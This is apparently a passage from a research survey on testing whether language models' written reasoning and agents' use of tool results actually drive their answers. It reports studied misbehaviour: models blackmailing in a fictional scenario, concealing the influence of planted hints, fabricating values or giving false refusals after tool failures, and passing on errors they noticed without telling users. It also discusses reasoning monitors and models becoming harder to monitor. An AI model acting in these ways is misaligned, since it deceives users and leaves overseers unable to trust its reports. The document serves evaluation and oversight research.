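Yet Khanzadeh also reports that, in its next steps, the agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its usual answer. An agent that does this has read the false premise and rejected it, but it gets the same score as one that ignores the reasoning altogether. In one case, the new first step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer was almost identical to the original (S = 0.97), as it should be if the agent knows the premise is false.

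Khanzadeh replies that a correction improves accuracy but still shows that the intermediate steps don't constrain the answer. This is partly right, because the agent could also draw on its memory, which could override the text. But a correction doesn't show that the original steps had no effect on the answer when nothing contradicted them. The low violation rate for mathematics may also reflect GPT-4o's limits. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from false steps in mathematics too, so most of their answers would count as violations under this scoring.

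The percentages are also unreliable. The text gives the sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another. The overall violation rate of 0.767 fits 23 out of 30. But a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 traces and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, so 30 traces can't have produced both.

### Keeping the later steps or rewriting them

Suppose the refund agent reasons in three steps: the record shows two charges, two identical charges a minute apart are a duplicate, so one should be refunded. A tester changes the first step to say that the record shows one charge, but doesn't change the record. If the agent then rewrites the later steps, it may check the record, notice the error and approve the refund. In that case, its answer stays the same because it used the record. If the tester keeps the original later steps, they still mention two charges, and the agent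 can get that fact from them instead of the record.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when researchers changed one step and kept the rest, models could still recover the correct answer from other steps. The paper therefore relies mainly on tests that keep a chosen group of steps and remove all the others.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two more variants. In one, the reasoning ends immediately after the inserted error, so the model can't correct it in writing. In the other, the model can't see the question and has to answer from the corrupted reasoning alone.

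| After the edit | Why the answer might stay the same | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the later steps | They repeat the original fact | Whether the edited step mattered before |
| Write new later steps | The model corrects the error or restates the missing fact | Whether it would have followed an error it couldn't detect |
| Stop and ask for the answer | The model works it out from the question | Whether the sudden stop changed its behavior |
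| Hide the question and ask for the answer | The remaining text still implies it | Whether the model relies on that text when it has the question |

When the model writes new steps, a tester should read them as well as the answer. The model may reject the edit openly, bring back the original fact without comment, or continue as if the edit weren't there. The last is the best sign that the edited step had no influence, but even then the model may have silently corrected it.

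Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models had solved. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupted steps to find where in a chain they had the most influence, also kept only correct answers. This selection separates bad reasoning from inability to do the task, but it leaves out the reasoning behind wrong answers, which may be the reasoning an overseer needs most.

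### Sentences the model would not have written

An inserted sentence can also fail because it doesn't fit the reasoning around it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

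The sentences from elsewhere had effects close to zero, while the sampled sentences had larger effects and eliminated blackmail in some cases. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sampled ones. Testing with handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is.

Sampling can only produce sentences that the model might plausibly write. If the account record shows two charges, the refund agent may never write that there was only one, so a tester who needs that sentence has to insert it by hand.

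Removed ideas also tend to come back. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning repeatedly until an idea was gone from all the remaining text. They then measured its effect as

D_KL[ p(outcome | idea absent) ‖ p(outcome | idea present) ],

where D_KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. Statements about the model's own survival usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and losing them barely changed the outcome (0.001 to 0.003). Plans for carrying out the blackmail mattered more. A simpler measure, which allowed ideas to return later, had shown little difference between kinds of sentence. The survival statements look like post-rationalization, even though a reader could easily take them for the motive.

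### Edits with one correct consequence

Somov and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing structured reasoning. The model fills in a structure m, such as a checklist, and gives an answer y. The researchers then replace m with an edited version m*, for which a fixed rule C gives one correct answer. They keep the original question and have the model write only a new answer y*, so it cannot write a correction.

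| Dataset | Task | Structure | Edit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | True-or-false rubric | Flip an item | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Database-style query | Change a column or operator | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict a program's output | Values of variables at each line | Change a value | 788 |

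The tests covered 12 models from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen models had their separate reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

The first score is the share of cases in which the model's answer agrees with its own structure:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ ],

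where N is the number of cases and 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The stricter score also requires the new answer to agree with the edited structure:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ* ].

The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of cases that looked consistent until the edit.

In one RiceChem example, a student explains why removing successive electrons from silicon takes more and more energy. Qwen-3 8B marks seven of the eight rubric items true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers change one item, on the link between potential energy and ionization energy, from true to false. The rule and the model now give 6, so the case counts toward both scores.

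Another example shows how strict F_Strong is. The model gives a different student 6 points, although its rubric has only four items marked true, so the grade breaks the rule. The researchers replace the rubric with the correct one, which has two items marked true, and the model changes the grade to 2. The case should count toward neither score because the first grade broke the rule, even though the model followed the correction. Somov and colleagues describe it as a success and mistakenly say that the first rubric supported a 6.

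These are averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published results. The last column is F_Strong divided by F_ID, which shows how much of the initial consistency remained after the edit.

| Dataset | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

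Somov and colleagues put the typical gap on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval at 18 to 23 points, which matches the averages when the largest model is excluded. TabFact's small gap is less impressive than it looks because the models' answers rarely agreed with their own queries even before any edits. That makes F_ID low, and the gap can't be larger than F_ID. Llama-3.2 3B has a gap of zero on TabFact because both its scores are zero.

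Models followed edits that corrupted a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This is a problem for a teacher who wants to fix a model's rubric and get the right grade. But corrections applied only to cases where the model had made a mistake. Those cases may have been harder, so the direction of the edit may not explain the whole difference.

On CRUXEval, the largest model had an F_ID of 0.74 but an F_Strong of only 0.16, possibly because it could still work from the code in the prompt. For example, suppose a program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result. The edited trace changes the first step's result from 4 to 7, so the rule requires an answer of 14, but the code still outputs 8. A model that answers 8 has ignored the trace but answered the original question correctly. This is like the self-correction in Project Ariadne, except that the model cannot write down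 the correction.

### Letting a tool apply the rule

A model might also fail to follow an edited rubric because it adds up the items wrongly. To test this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to a program that applies C. The gap then fell below 0.03 in most cases. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, the gap was at most 0.03 with the program, while the paper gives two different figures for the gap without it, 0.41 and 0.63.

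Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. For CRUXEval, they instead take the improvement as evidence of bypass, because a model that has to pass on the trace can't compute the output directly from the code. The tool removes both problems, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show which one caused the failure. It does show that a person's edits are much more likely to control the result if the model only has to copy the structure and a program computes the result from it.

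The gap was smaller with the tool, but average accuracy was lower on three of the four datasets. On TabFact, for example, it fell from 0.49 to 0.28.

Changing the instructions was less reliable. Telling models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised F_Strong on AVeriTeC from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B but lowered it from 0.10 to 0.01 for the largest Qwen model. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer answers that follow the edit raised its score on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 but left F_Strong at about 0.3.

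### Planting a hint and looking for a mention

Editing tests can show that an answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning leaves out something else that influenced the answer. Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint in the question, a method that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

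1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some of the variation comes from the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

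Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* that a hint raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by a roughly constant amount on average. The effect persisted even when the prompt warned that the source was inaccurate. If the increase in log-odds were 2, an answer with a 30% chance would rise to 76%, but one with a 1% chance would rise only to 7%. Hint tests therefore mostly select questions on which the hinted answer was already plausible to the model, rather than a random sample of questions.

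The method also works only with models that follow hints, and Anthropic has said that some of its newer models do so too rarely for these tests to be informative. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behavior well, but this is an overall assessment, so it can't be compared with the earlier percentages.

Some inconsistencies appear without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such inconsistencies reached 13% in some production models but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

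Asking a model to explain its answer afterward doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that planting text directly in models' reasoning changed their outputs. When asked why, the models failed to acknowledge the planted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

### Whether a missing hint makes reasoning unfaithful

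A hint test and an editing test can give conflicting results for the same chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with dots in cases where small models had followed a hint without mentioning it. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it didn't mention, cut it off after each sentence, and pasted each partial version into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

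Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. To support this, they sampled many chains of thought per question and found that one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. However, a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and the one chain of thought a user usually sees would usually omit it. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers.

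### Whether unneeded reasoning is unfaithful

Disagreement is harder to resolve when a model gives the same answer after the tester removes all its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues argue that there is then no strong reason to trust the reasoning, because nothing forced it to match whatever produced the answer. They also found that on seven of their eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than a 175-billion-parameter model did. This may be because more capable models need the written reasoning less.

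This worries people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. If a model has to write down a plan to carry it out, a monitor can catch the plan. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable, although it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

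Reasoning that a model didn't need to reach its answer can still be accurate. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can explain why without using the explanation to find the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful. A model could likewise work through a problem internally and then write down the same steps.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call reasoning faithful if it helps a second model predict what the first would answer when the input changes. When the input contains a hint, the second model must predict what the first would answer without it. Training models on reasoning that passed this test raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. The trained models could still follow hints, since the training rewarded them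 for disclosing the influence and not for resisting it. The improvement didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A teacher who edits a rubric needs the grade to depend on it, so a model that grades some other way is no use to her, even if its rubrics are accurate. An overseer who wants to know why the refund agent approved a claim may not need the decision to depend on the written explanation. If the agent writes that it approved the refund because the record shows two charges, the overseer needs to know whether it would have refused if the record had shown only one. Editing that sentence can't show this, because the record would still show two charges. The tester has to change the record and let the agent reason again from the start.

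## Removing and replacing the tool results of agents

The refund agent gets the account record by calling a tool, so a tester who wants to change the record has to change what the tool returns. An agent may make dozens of these calls in one run. For each call, the agent decides whether it needs the tool, sends the call, receives the result and answers, and each of these four steps can go wrong in a different way.

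| Step | Failure | Example | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide and call | Call skipped | The agent approves the refund without looking up the account | Read the log |
| Receive | Result invented | The lookup returns nothing usable, and the agent reports two charges | Compare the answer with the log |
| Answer | Result ignored | The record shows one charge, and the agent acts as if it showed two | Replace the result with one that implies a different answer |
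| Answer | Result trusted wrongly | The record lists a charge of −$40,000, and the agent repeats it | Replace the result with one that is known to be wrong |

A reader can detect the first two failures from the log, even when the agent words its answer as though it had made the call, but usually can't detect the last two that way.

### Forbidding the tools

The most thorough removal test is in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, which studies two vision-language agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both write short programs to crop an image, enlarge it or do arithmetic, then continue from the program's output. In one case, the agent was asked what a glove in a photo of street food was made of. It wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same photo, and then answered. A model without tools got the right answer on its first try.

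The researchers compared five settings on 15 benchmarks, which cover photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics:

1. The agent runs as released, with its tools.
2. The same agent runs with a prompt that forbids code.
3. A separate model answers by reasoning in text. It sees the images but has never seen a tool call. The researchers trained it on material from DeepEyesV2's training data, after another model had rewritten the tool steps as ordinary reasoning.
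4. The agent's call stays in the run, but an empty placeholder replaces the result.
5. The result stays, but the researchers delete the call.

The last two settings edit runs that the agent has already produced and then have it write the final answer again.

Forbidding tools had no consistent effect on accuracy. DeepEyesV2's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but rose from 37.8% to 43.1% on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark. Thyme's scores changed by at most 1.5 points on every benchmark except one, where its score fell by 5.7 points.

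The researchers then checked how many of the problems each agent had solved with tools were also solved in the second setting, the third or both. The share was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. The exceptions were concentrated in a few benchmarks. On MathVision, a hard mathematics set, 25.7% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools went unsolved without them, compared with 0.7% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

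These percentages allow two attempts at each problem without tools, one of them by a different model. The benchmark-level results allow a stricter count. When tools were forbidden, DeepEyesV2 itself missed about 15% of the problems it had solved with them, and Thyme missed about 9%. The models would miss some of those problems in any rerun, even with tools. The researchers report that average scores moved by up to 1.3 points between runs, but not how many individual answers changed.

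Thyme's 96.0% is also weak evidence about tools, because Thyme rarely used them. It called a tool in only 804 runs across the 15 benchmarks, while DeepEyesV2 did so in 28,144, which makes DeepEyesV2's figure more informative. Thyme solved about 16,900 problems, so at least 95% of its correct answers came from runs with no tool result to remove.

In the runs where the agents called a tool, the gains and losses nearly canceled out. DeepEyesV2 got 9.3% of these questions right only with tools and 9.4% right only without them. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Some of the changes in each direction are probably random variation.

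### Needing a tool and using it

These results show that the agents rarely needed their tools, but not that they ignored them. Someone who can add up a bill in her head may still use a calculator and copy down the total. She would get the same answer without the calculator, but a different one if the calculator were faulty.

The study's own analysis includes likely examples of this. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read each run and classify what the tool contributed. In DeepEyesV2's runs on charts, it classified 56.6% of the results as only confirming what the agent had already concluded. In some other runs, it found that the tool had supplied new and correct information that the agent used. Yet with tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 had solved 59.7% of those problems and Thyme 79.4%. The tool result may well have produced the answer in these runs, although the agent could have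 managed without it. Qwen3-VL-30B only read the logs, so its labels can't show whether it did either.

### Keeping only the call or only the result

Settings 4 and 5 come closer to testing dependence, because they change one part of a finished run. These are some of DeepEyesV2's scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Full run | Call kept, result blanked | Result kept, call deleted | Tools forbidden |
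|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| TreeBench (photographs) | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |
| DynaMath | 57.6 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 57.9 |

Blanking the tool's result lowered scores on these benchmarks by at most about four points, while deleting the call lowered them by between seven and twelve. The researchers conclude that DeepEyesV2's behavior depends more on the format of calling a tool than on what the tool returns.

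Another possible explanation is that the agent had already read the numbers off the chart and typed them into the call, which is a program. If so, blanking the result removes only a final calculation that the agent can do itself, and the call is more than a format. Deleting the call also leaves a result with no visible source. On the three mathematics benchmarks in the table, the agent did worse with the call deleted than with tools forbidden altogether, so the unexplained result may have confused it.

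For Thyme, the researchers report the opposite pattern, with the result mattering slightly more than the call. This is hard to accept, because Thyme called a tool in only 16 chart runs, so the edits could have affected almost none of its chart answers. Even so, the edited runs differed from the originals in correctness on about 4% of chart questions. That 4% is probably ordinary variation between runs, and the differences between Thyme's two edited settings are all smaller than that.

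### Rewards for calling a tool

Training may explain some of the useless calls. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, cite an earlier study of image-cropping agents in which only about half of the correct answers came with a crop of the region the question asked about. They attribute this partly to training rewards that give a bonus for any correct answer that comes with a tool call, whether or not the call helped.

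To fix this, Wang and colleagues have the model judge whether each new image shows what the question asks about. If it doesn't, the agent receives the judgment without the image, and the bonus shrinks as the share of unhelpful calls grows. They first tested whether such judgments were useful by giving existing agents judgments from a larger model, without retraining the agents. Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. DeepEyes, an earlier version of DeepEyesV2, improved on four and got worse on two.

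Like the detectors that check whether an image fits a question, this judge tests only whether a crop is relevant, so an agent could pass the test and still ignore the crop.

### Replacing a result with one that contradicts memory

*ToolFailBench* uses a swap test. In 750 tasks across finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the model needs to call a tool, which returns a made-up value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might return a stock price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. Another 250 tasks are controls, in which the model should explain general concepts without calling a tool.

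A fixed set of rules and two language models label each run by majority vote. The table shows percentages for six of the 19 models. The first four columns cover all 750 tasks and add up to about 100, and the last covers the controls.

| Model | Call skipped | Result ignored | Details invented | Result used correctly | Unneeded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 86.3 | 0.8 |
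| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 79.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 47.3 | 98.4 |

Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, and all but one skipped the call far more often than they ignored the result. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, called a tool on nearly every control task, where it needed none, and ignored the result in 30.4% of the tasks that did need one. Excluding tasks where it skipped the call raises that rate to about 38%, because a model can't ignore a result it never requested. The same correction raises GPT-5.4 mini's rate only from 5.5% to 6.4%.

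Two features of the design probably keep these rates low. The first is the prompt, which in the finance version tells the model that "the tool return is ground truth" and calls this the most important rule. A deployed agent may have no such instruction.

The second is that the benchmark never measures the prior answer, which is what each model would say without the tool. It only uses values chosen to differ from what a model would probably remember. If a model remembers nothing about a property listing, it has no prior answer that could conflict with the listing price the tool returns. This could explain the differences between subjects. By the rules alone, which are stricter than the majority vote, the typical model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, and models may remember share prices more firmly than security advisories.

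### Results that agents should have doubted

Other researchers have run nearly the same experiment with the opposite idea of success. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, fed wrong results to 14 models and counted how often the error reached the final answer. They tested three tools:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
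- **A second agent.** The models asked a helper agent for summaries of papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary, so that the helper described a well-known neural network design as using convolution when it uses attention.
- **Running code.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed the size of every number the code printed, by a factor of up to two, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

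They also asked the models every question three times without tools, which gave them the prior answers that *ToolFailBench* lacks. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Wrong result adopted | Wrong result adopted when the prior answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Newer and larger models also adopted wrong search results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each did so about half the time. In cases where they had answered correctly without the tool, they did so 33% to 40% of the time.

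The models adopted implausible answers less often. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%.

These agents often mentioned the problem in their reasoning but passed on the error anyway. Qwen3-235B's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of the runs where it adopted a wrong result from code, and in 64.2% it included the correct value. Across the search and code runs with adopted errors, only 4.2% of final answers included a warning to the user, so an overseer who read only the answers would miss nearly all of this doubt.

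Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted the same wrong code output 40.2% of the time when it came back from a tool call, but 1.8% of the time when it appeared in the user's message. For search results, the two rates were almost the same. The conditions also differed in whether the models could call the tool, so the tool's authority may not explain the whole gap for code output. Still, pasting altered evidence into a prompt may not predict what an agent does when its own tool returns that evidence.

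Instructions helped a little. Telling the six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, and did not reduce accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their prior knowledge reduced adoption for search to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

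### Deciding which source deserved trust

In both studies, models usually follow the tool when it disagrees with their memory. *ToolFailBench* scores this as correct and finds that most models rarely ignore their tools, while Yang and colleagues score it as a failure and find that models rely on their tools far too heavily. An agent that copied every tool result would never ignore a result in the first study, but would adopt every error in the second.

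A tester therefore has to decide in advance which source deserves trust in each case.

| | The tool's value is right | The tool's value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The prior answer is right** | The two agree, so the test shows nothing | The agent should keep its answer and mention the conflict |
| **The prior answer is wrong** | The agent should follow the tool | The agent should express doubt if it has any way to detect the error |

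An agent needs to use correct tool results and reject wrong ones. A test with only correct results can reward an agent that accepts every result, and a test with only wrong results can reward one that ignores them all.

It also matters whether the agent could have recognized that the results were wrong. In the search test, the researchers rewrote every result that bore on the answer, so the agent saw several web pages that agreed with one another and could check them only against its memory. Trusting the pages is often reasonable, especially for facts that change. Trusting a wrong arithmetic result is harder to excuse, because the right answer never changes and the models could work it out themselves 85% of the time.

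Whether an agent should trust a tool result matters less for detecting bypass. If the agent adopts a changed value, its answer depended on the result. If it keeps its prior answer, it may still have read the result and rejected it, just as a model may read edited reasoning and reject it. Extra tool calls can be a sign of this, and nearly every model in the study made more calls when the code output was wrong.

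### Comparing a bad result with no result

A third run, in which the tool returns no evidence, shows whether misleading evidence is worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) changed only what the tool returned, keeping the prompt, the available actions and the step limit the same. This isolates the effect of the tool's results better than forbidding tools, which also changes the prompt.

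| Task | Model | Correct results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems, with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The misleading search results were paragraphs from the wrong pages.

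All the models did much worse with misleading results than with none, but not all of the loss comes from believing the wrong text. With misleading results, GPT-4o averaged 7.8 steps out of a maximum of eight, so many runs probably used up their steps on fruitless searches. FEVER has only three possible labels, so a score of 11.0% is well below guessing, which also suggests many runs ended without a proper verdict. An agent that keeps searching because the results look irrelevant has made a different mistake from one that believes them, and a tester would have to read the final answers to tell the two apart.

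The benefit of rejecting bad results is limited by how well the agent can answer without evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried accepting a result only if repeated queries returned consistent text. With Qwen2.5-7B, this check caught nearly all misleading results when most results were misleading, but accuracy improved only modestly because the agent then had to answer without evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA without evidence, the check did harm.

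### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tester who removes a tool result has to return something in its place, and the replacement can determine how the agent behaves. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests this with 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The agent must call a tool, which never returns a usable answer, even on retries. The agent can't answer from memory because the systems are fictional.

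Suppose the tool reports success but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". The study sorts the possible responses into four types:

- An honest report states that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, for example that the agent isn't able to access balances.
- A hedged answer passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives a balance without any warning. The agent may invent one, such as $4,182.30, or repeat "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance.

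The study counts unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. Its main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool was described as able to answer. With a typical business prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Nearly all of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on what the tool sent back:

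| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| Empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| Response without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | Success | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | Success | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

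The model reported failures honestly when the tool returned an error. It made mistakes when it had to infer that a call marked as successful had failed, especially when the result contained something else in place of the expected value.

The 45.3% fabrication rate may overstate the danger to users because it counts repeated placeholders together with invented values. Someone who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" will probably realize that something is missing, so an invented balance is much worse. Also, a model in the same family as the one under test assigned the labels, and the researchers compared them with one person's labels on only 30 responses.

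Adding a short instruction to the prompt reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%, or six of 688. The instruction required the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" for any unusable value. An instruction to check the result, with no failure option, reduced dishonest responses only to 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an approved alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

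The status line might also make an agent reject good results. The benchmark can't measure how often this would happen, because every result in it was unusable, so "FAILED" was always the right choice. A developer should test the instruction on valid results before relying on it.

A tester who removes the account record should therefore report what the agent received in its place. If the refund agent receives an error message, it will probably report the error, but if it receives an empty record marked as a success, it may invent two charges.

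### Long results that the agent doesn't open

An agent can also miss a result that is correct and available. To save space in the model's input, many systems write long tool outputs to a file and give the agent only a short summary or table of contents. The agent then has to choose what to open.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur et al., 2026) studied this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents had to set up a simulation, run it and answer one of 158 multiple-choice questions about the output. In one condition, the simulator's report appeared directly in the agent's input, shortened if it was very long. In another, the agent got the report's table of contents and could choose which sections to open.

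When they had the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't read any of the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read a smaller file that they had told the simulator to write. That file contained the same values with more digits, which caused a surprising number of errors. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 and chose that option, which was wrong. When a wrong option matched the truncated value, GPT-5.2 chose it in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

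PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find the step at which a run went wrong. For every run with a numerical answer, they checked whether the agent's simulation produced the correct value, if so whether the agent saw it, and if it did, whether it answered correctly. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent saw the correct value and answered correctly.

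| GPT-5.2's condition | Value produced | Value seen, if produced | Correct answer, if seen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the input | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | about 60% |
| Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | about 47% |
| Table of contents, told to round correctly | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | about 48% |
| Table of contents, told to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | about 59% |

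GPT-5.2 ran the right simulation about equally often in all four conditions, so most of the loss came after that step. An instruction to round correctly made almost no difference. Naming the report as the authoritative source fixed most of the problem, because the agent then read the report, which already gave the value to the right number of digits.

To confirm that the form of the output was responsible, the researchers paused each GPT-5.2 run just after its first successful simulation and continued it twice, once with the report in the input and once with the table of contents. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents, although the simulation was identical.

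The size of this loss depends on the questions, whose options often differ only in the last digit. In most jobs, a pH of 2.750 would do just as well as 2.751. But the habit of leaving the report unopened didn't depend on the answer options. When GPT-5.4 had to write in the number itself, it still didn't open the report on 97 of 145 questions.

The unopened report can also make swap tests misleading. If a tester changed the pH in the report, the answer would often stay the same, and the tester might conclude that the agent had ignored its simulation when it had actually taken the value from a second copy. This is the problem of redundant evidence again, except that here the agent created the extra copy during the run. To avoid it, the tester has to change the value inside the simulator, before the simulator writes either file.

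## Designing a faithfulness audit of an agent

A faithfulness audit checks whether an agent's decisions depended on the evidence it gives as its reasons. One run can contain several such reasons, each resting on different evidence, so the auditor has to test them one at a time. The procedure below combines removal and swap tests with a check on how much the agent's answers vary anyway:

1. List every statement in the run that claims or implies reliance on some evidence.
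2. Check the log to see whether the evidence reached the agent before it acted.
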